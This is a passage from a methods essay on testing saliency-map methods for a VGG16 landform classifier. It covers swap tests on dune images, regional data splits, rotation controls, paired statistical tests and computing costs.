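Judges could recognise a method by the look of its maps. To prevent this, the team could average every map onto the same coarse grid, enlarge them all the same way and give them the same spread of colours. Judges would then lack the detail they need to score shape, so a program should score it by comparing the full-resolution maps with traced outlines.

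At least two people should judge every map. Suppose each passes 80% of the maps and they agree on 85%. If they passed 80% at random, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, so 85% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With about 250 test images, each judge would see 2,000 maps, which takes five and a half hours at ten seconds a map.

### Changing the fill value, reference image and seed

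The team should draw the occlusion and integrated-gradients maps with several fills and reference images: black, the average training colour, a blurred copy of the image, and a copy with ground in place of the dunes. According to Klotz and colleagues, Sturmfels and co-workers compared references for integrated gradients and found that choosing a suitable one requires knowledge of the subject. For dunes, the copy with ground in their place is the closest test of what the network would do if the dunes were absent, so its map should agree best with the swap test.

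If the dunes are red with a black reference but not with this copy, the black-reference map may reflect only how bright the dunes are. That isn't necessarily an error, but the map doesn't answer the question about dunes and gravel.

As a further check, the team would train the network from several random seeds and run the swap test on each trained network. In a pretrained VGG16, the seed would mainly affect the order of the training images and the starting weights of any new layers. Suppose changing the ground lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in one network, 2 in another and 4 in a third. The share of attribution on the ground should rise in the same order. If it stays the same, the saliency method fails to show a real difference between the networks. If the maps vary although the networks respond similarly to the swaps, the method is probably unstable.

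### Splitting the images by region

Hsu and Li's random split can put images of the same desert, with the same gravel, lighting and camera settings, in both the training and test sets. A regional split puts all the images from one region in the same set.

Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, measured how much testing on tiles from the training sites overstates the performance of networks that map tree species in drone images. They photographed 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 metres square, and cut each site into about 1,500 tiles. They trained networks on 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites, then tested them on the remaining tiles from those sites and on tiles from seven unseen sites. Compared with testing on the unseen sites, testing on the training sites overstated performance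 by 27.9% with 10 training sites, 17.7% with 25 and 14.6% with 40. Randomly flipping the training images or changing their colours did not reduce the gap.

The Black Forest tiles were under three metres wide and lay side by side, and neighbouring tiles sometimes showed the same tree. Landform images are usually much further apart, so the gap may be smaller. But Hsu and Li's training set is small, and in the Black Forest a small training set widened the gap.

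A model can use its inputs to recognise a place, as an example from ecology shows. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite, climite and terrain data. The model explained 53% of the variation with a random split, 14% with a regional split, and almost none when the nearest training data were over 100 kilometres away. A model given only the coordinates did about as well. The satellite and environmental data could predict a location with a typical error of about 25 kilometres, so the original model had probably used them mostly as a substitute for coordinates. A network could use gravel to recognise a desert in the same way.

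Not every dataset shows this effect. *Fields of The World* (2024), a set of satellite images for mapping farm fields, randomly assigned blocks of three by three image patches to the training or test set. Test patches next to training patches did not score statistically significantly better than those without such neighbours. But only one patch separates the middle of a block from the surrounding blocks, so this is weak evidence about whether the model would work in an unfamiliar region.

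A regional split can also be too harsh a test. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that the distance between training and test data should match the distance between the training data and the places where the model will be used. A random split is suitable when the training data are spread evenly over the area to be mapped, while a regional split suits a model that will be used in a new area. They add that models built to generate explanations may need a different kind of evaluation. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports both splits and treats them as bounds on the true performance. That seems sensible for landforms, since a team may not know where others will use its network.

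The dune images would need locations, which someone might have to recover from the source imagery if the public files lack them. The team could then sort the deserts into five groups and train five networks, leaving out a different group each time. All of the roughly 100 dune images would be used for testing once, compared with about 30 under the original split. The team should leave a gap between neighbouring groups, because images on either side of a boundary can be adjacent, as *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) warns.

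If accuracy on dunes drops in unseen deserts, the network may have relied on familiar ground, or the new dunes may have an unfamiliar shape. Moving the new dunes onto familiar gravel can distinguish between these explanations. If the log-odds recover, the ground was the problem, and a faithful saliency map should give more positive attribution to the familiar gravel than to the unfamiliar ground.

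### Making the shadows fall the other way

People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a crater can look like a hill when the shadows in an image fall towards the top. Craters and hills are both classes in Hsu and Li's data, and a network could make the same mistake if most of its training images were lit from one side.

One control is to rotate the crater and hill images by 180 degrees and count how many labels switch between the two classes. Rotated lake images are a useful comparison because lakes have little relief. If their labels change just as often, the network is probably reacting to unfamiliar orientations in general. If mainly the crater and hill labels change, the network is probably using the direction of the shading. A faithful saliency map should then mark the lit and shaded slopes, and one that marks only the surrounding plain would be suspect.

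If rotating the image leaves the label and its log-odds unchanged, the team can rotate the new saliency map back and compare it with the original. If the maps differ greatly, the team would need to run another swap test on the rotated image, since the same output may be based on different evidence.

Kattenborn and colleagues note that flipping an image can produce shadows that the sun could never cast. Rotating the image changes the direction of the shadows, but also of everything else, including coastlines and dune crests. Where elevation data are available, rendering the same terrain with light from each side would be a cleaner test. Judges should see the traced outline and the correct label, or they may mistake a crater for a hill.

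### Working through the dune image

In the disputed image, Grad-CAM marked the surrounding ground, while occlusion and integrated gradients marked the dunes. The table shows how the swap test and the two extra networks would help explain the disagreement.

| Swap test on the original network | Maps of the two extra networks | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Output follows the dunes | Grad-CAM marks the ground for both | Grad-CAM put its scores in the wrong place |
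| Output follows the dunes | Grad-CAM is right for both | Grad-CAM failed here for a reason the extra networks don't share |
| Output follows the ground | Occlusion and integrated gradients mark the dunes for both | The network relies on context, and the majority of the maps hid it |
| Output needs both | Each method is right for both | Each map showed only part of the evidence |
| Output accepts either | Any result | The maps can't settle it until the team hides both cues together |
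| Harmless edits change the output as much as the swaps do | Any result | None, until the team makes better edits |

Suppose the log-odds are 4.0 for the original image, 3.6 with the dunes on different ground, −1.5 for the gravel alone and −2.0 for that different ground alone. Removing the dunes lowers the log-odds by about 5.5 on either ground, while changing the ground lowers them by only 0.4 or 0.5. The network relies mainly on the dunes, so Grad-CAM's map of this image is wrong about the main evidence. HiResCAM would show whether averaging the gradients caused the error.

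If the values were instead 4.0, −1.5, 3.6 and −2.0, Grad-CAM would be right and the other two methods would have missed the gravel. Redrawing their maps with ground instead of black as the fill or reference would show whether using black caused them to miss it. The regional split would show whether relying on gravel makes the network less accurate in other deserts.

One image might be unusual, so the team should repeat the swaps on all the dune images and report how often each pattern occurs. A network may well rely on the dunes in most images and on the gravel in the rest.

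### Comparing two methods on the same images

Because every method explains the same images, a paired test can compare two methods image by image. For pass-or-fail results, the test uses only the images where one method passed and the other failed. If the methods were equally good, each should pass on about half of these images.

On the 73 images with several objects, integrated gradients passed on about six more than Grad-CAM, but Hsu and Li's totals don't show how many images the two methods disagreed on. Integrated gradients might have won on six and Grad-CAM on none. The chance of a split at least this uneven between equally good methods is

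$$p = 2 \times 0.5^{6} \approx 0.03$$

But integrated gradients might also have done better on 21 images and Grad-CAM on 15, which gives $p \approx 0.41$. The same totals could be fairly good evidence of a difference or almost none. Publishing the result for each image would show which.

For numerical scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test also considers the size of each difference. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each method. Suppose removing the pixels marked by one method lowers the log-odds more than removing those marked by another on five images, by 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, but less on a sixth, by 0.1. The loss has rank 1 and the wins have ranks 2 to 6, which add up to 20. This gives $p \approx 0.06$, whereas counting only wins and losses gives 0.22. Klotz and colleagues' reliability check uses the same test to compare a score before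 and after a change to the image or network.

Both tests assume that the images are independent. Thirty images of one desert may not be, because the desert's gravel could make the same method score better on all of them. The team should therefore average the differences within each region and then compare regions. It should also repeat the comparison on the networks trained from other seeds, because a small $p$ value for one network is little evidence that the result will hold for another.

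### Published guidelines and the cost of computation

Klotz and colleagues end their study of satellite images with four guidelines. Two of them, described earlier, are to use robustness and randomisation scores and to start with Grad-CAM. Another is to treat faithfulness scores with caution, removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and replacing them with the mean value. The last is to use localisation scores only with accurate pixel-level outlines, preferably scores that account for class size, and to interpret compactness scores with the same concern in mind.

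The advice on localisation applies directly, since Hsu and Li's boxes are not pixel-level outlines. The advice on Grad-CAM is less suitable for Hsu and Li's VGG16, because Klotz and colleagues tested it only on ResNets, where averaging the gradients causes no error. They also recommend calculating robustness scores with noise that could occur in the real images. For radar this means speckle, which multiplies the signal, and for multispectral images it usually means noise added to the signal.

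Klotz and colleagues calculated their ten scores with Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks. They kept its default settings but had to modify it for images with several labels. Quantus would save a team from programming the scores itself, but the team would still have to handle the swaps, the extra networks and the judging separately. The team should also run the scores on a random map and on a network with a known answer to reveal any score whose direction is reversed.

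Computing time depends heavily on the choice of scores. Klotz and colleagues report average times of 13.3 seconds for IROF, 12.0 for the local Lipschitz estimate and 11.1 for weight randomisation, while the localisation and compactness scores take less than 0.2 seconds each. At these speeds, running the three slow scores on three methods and all 826 images would take about 25 hours for one network. It would probably take longer in practice, because Klotz and colleagues used images smaller than a standard VGG16 input and faster hardware than Hsu and Li.

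Occlusion could take far more computing time. Moving the patch one pixel at a time over 826 images takes about 41 million runs of the network, or 207 million for networks trained from five seeds. At 1,000 runs a second, the 207 million runs would take more than two days. Moving the patch eight pixels at a time needs 64 times fewer runs and brings the total under an hour, but produces a coarser map. Computing the robustness scores means redrawing each map several times, so with occlusion they are practical only at the larger step. The swap test needs only four runs per image for each new ground, and most of the time it takes is spent tracing dunes by hand.
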